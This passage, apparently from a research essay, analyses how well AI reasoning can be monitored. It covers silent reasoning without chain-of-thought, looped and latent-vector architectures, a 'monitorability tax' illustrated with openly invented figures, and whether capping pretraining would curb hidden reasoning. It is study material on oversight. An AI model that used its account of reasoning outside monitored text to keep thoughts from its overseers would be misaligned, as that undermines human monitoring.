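How much the loops contributed is hard to tell. Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth may suggest that they mattered little. But a little extra depth helps a lot on problems with a parallel shortcut, such as the shuffling game, and much less when every step depends on the last. Measuring tasks in human minutes doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Plotting perplexity against no-CoT ability would help explain Astra's silent reasoning. If Astra fell on the same line as earlier models without loops, better prediction would be enough to explain it. If Astra did much better than its perplexity predicted, the architecture or later training probably helped. OpenAI has published the relationship for its own models, and draganover wants every frontier developer to do the same.

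The effect of greater capability on monitoring also depends on where the capability comes from. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became much more capable by reasoning at length in text, which gave monitors more to read. This kind of progress can make models easier to monitor, while better pretraining lets them leave more of their reasoning out of the text. Training incentives also affect how much they actually leave out. A developer who rewards short answers will probably get less text than one who rewards informative reasoning, even if their models are equally capable.

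Monitorability can also fall for reasons unrelated to a model's capabilities. During AISI's tests, OpenAI's interface often failed to supply the summaries of Astra's reasoning that outside users normally receive, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI could fix that without changing the model. The evidence so far supports the view that greater capability is an important cause of better silent reasoning, but not that it is the only cause of lower monitorability.

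### What would show a rising tax

None of these trends measures the monitorability tax, which is the disadvantage of keeping text compared with the alternative. The tax can rise without a fall in monitorability, which is how much a model's text reveals, and vice versa, as these invented figures illustrate. Here the tax is the computing that a text model needs, divided by what a latent model of the same size needs for the same score.

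| Model size | Monitorability of the text model | Tax, if it stays flat | Tax, if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Large | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The performance lost by reasoning in text could even shrink as models grow. If a standard model can already do 30 minutes of work between one token and the next, extra vectors or loops may add less. A developer would then lose little by leaving them out, but the model's text would also be less useful to a monitor.

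To find out whether the cost rises with model size, researchers would have to compare text and latent reasoning at several model sizes, with equal compute for both. Some published comparisons meet part of this requirement. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, for example, covers a wide range of model sizes but no latent reasoning models.

The comparisons of looped and standard models come closest to testing this. SMELT matched training computation, but the range of savings it reports doesn't alone show that savings increase with model size. Loopie overtook its standard counterpart only late in training, which hints that the disadvantage of not looping could grow as training runs get longer. However, looped models still write text, so these studies measure only the effect of a small step away from it.

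Results for continuous thoughts hint at the opposite, since Coconut's vectors helped the larger of two Llama models less than the smaller one. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the gains were measured against a model that wrote no reasoning.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much progress a developer would lose by limiting pretraining to hold down silent reasoning. Among open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download) with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose 52% as fast as they did for the leading open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a developer who kept perplexity fixed would take two years to make about one year's worth of ordinary progress. It would be nearly one year behind an unrestricted rival after two years and nearly two years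 behind after four, and the gap would keep growing.

Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushed developers to focus entirely on later training. A cap would also restrict much more than silent reasoning, since models with lower perplexity have better general knowledge and understanding. It might not even limit silent reasoning, because reinforcement learning and changes in architecture could keep improving it.
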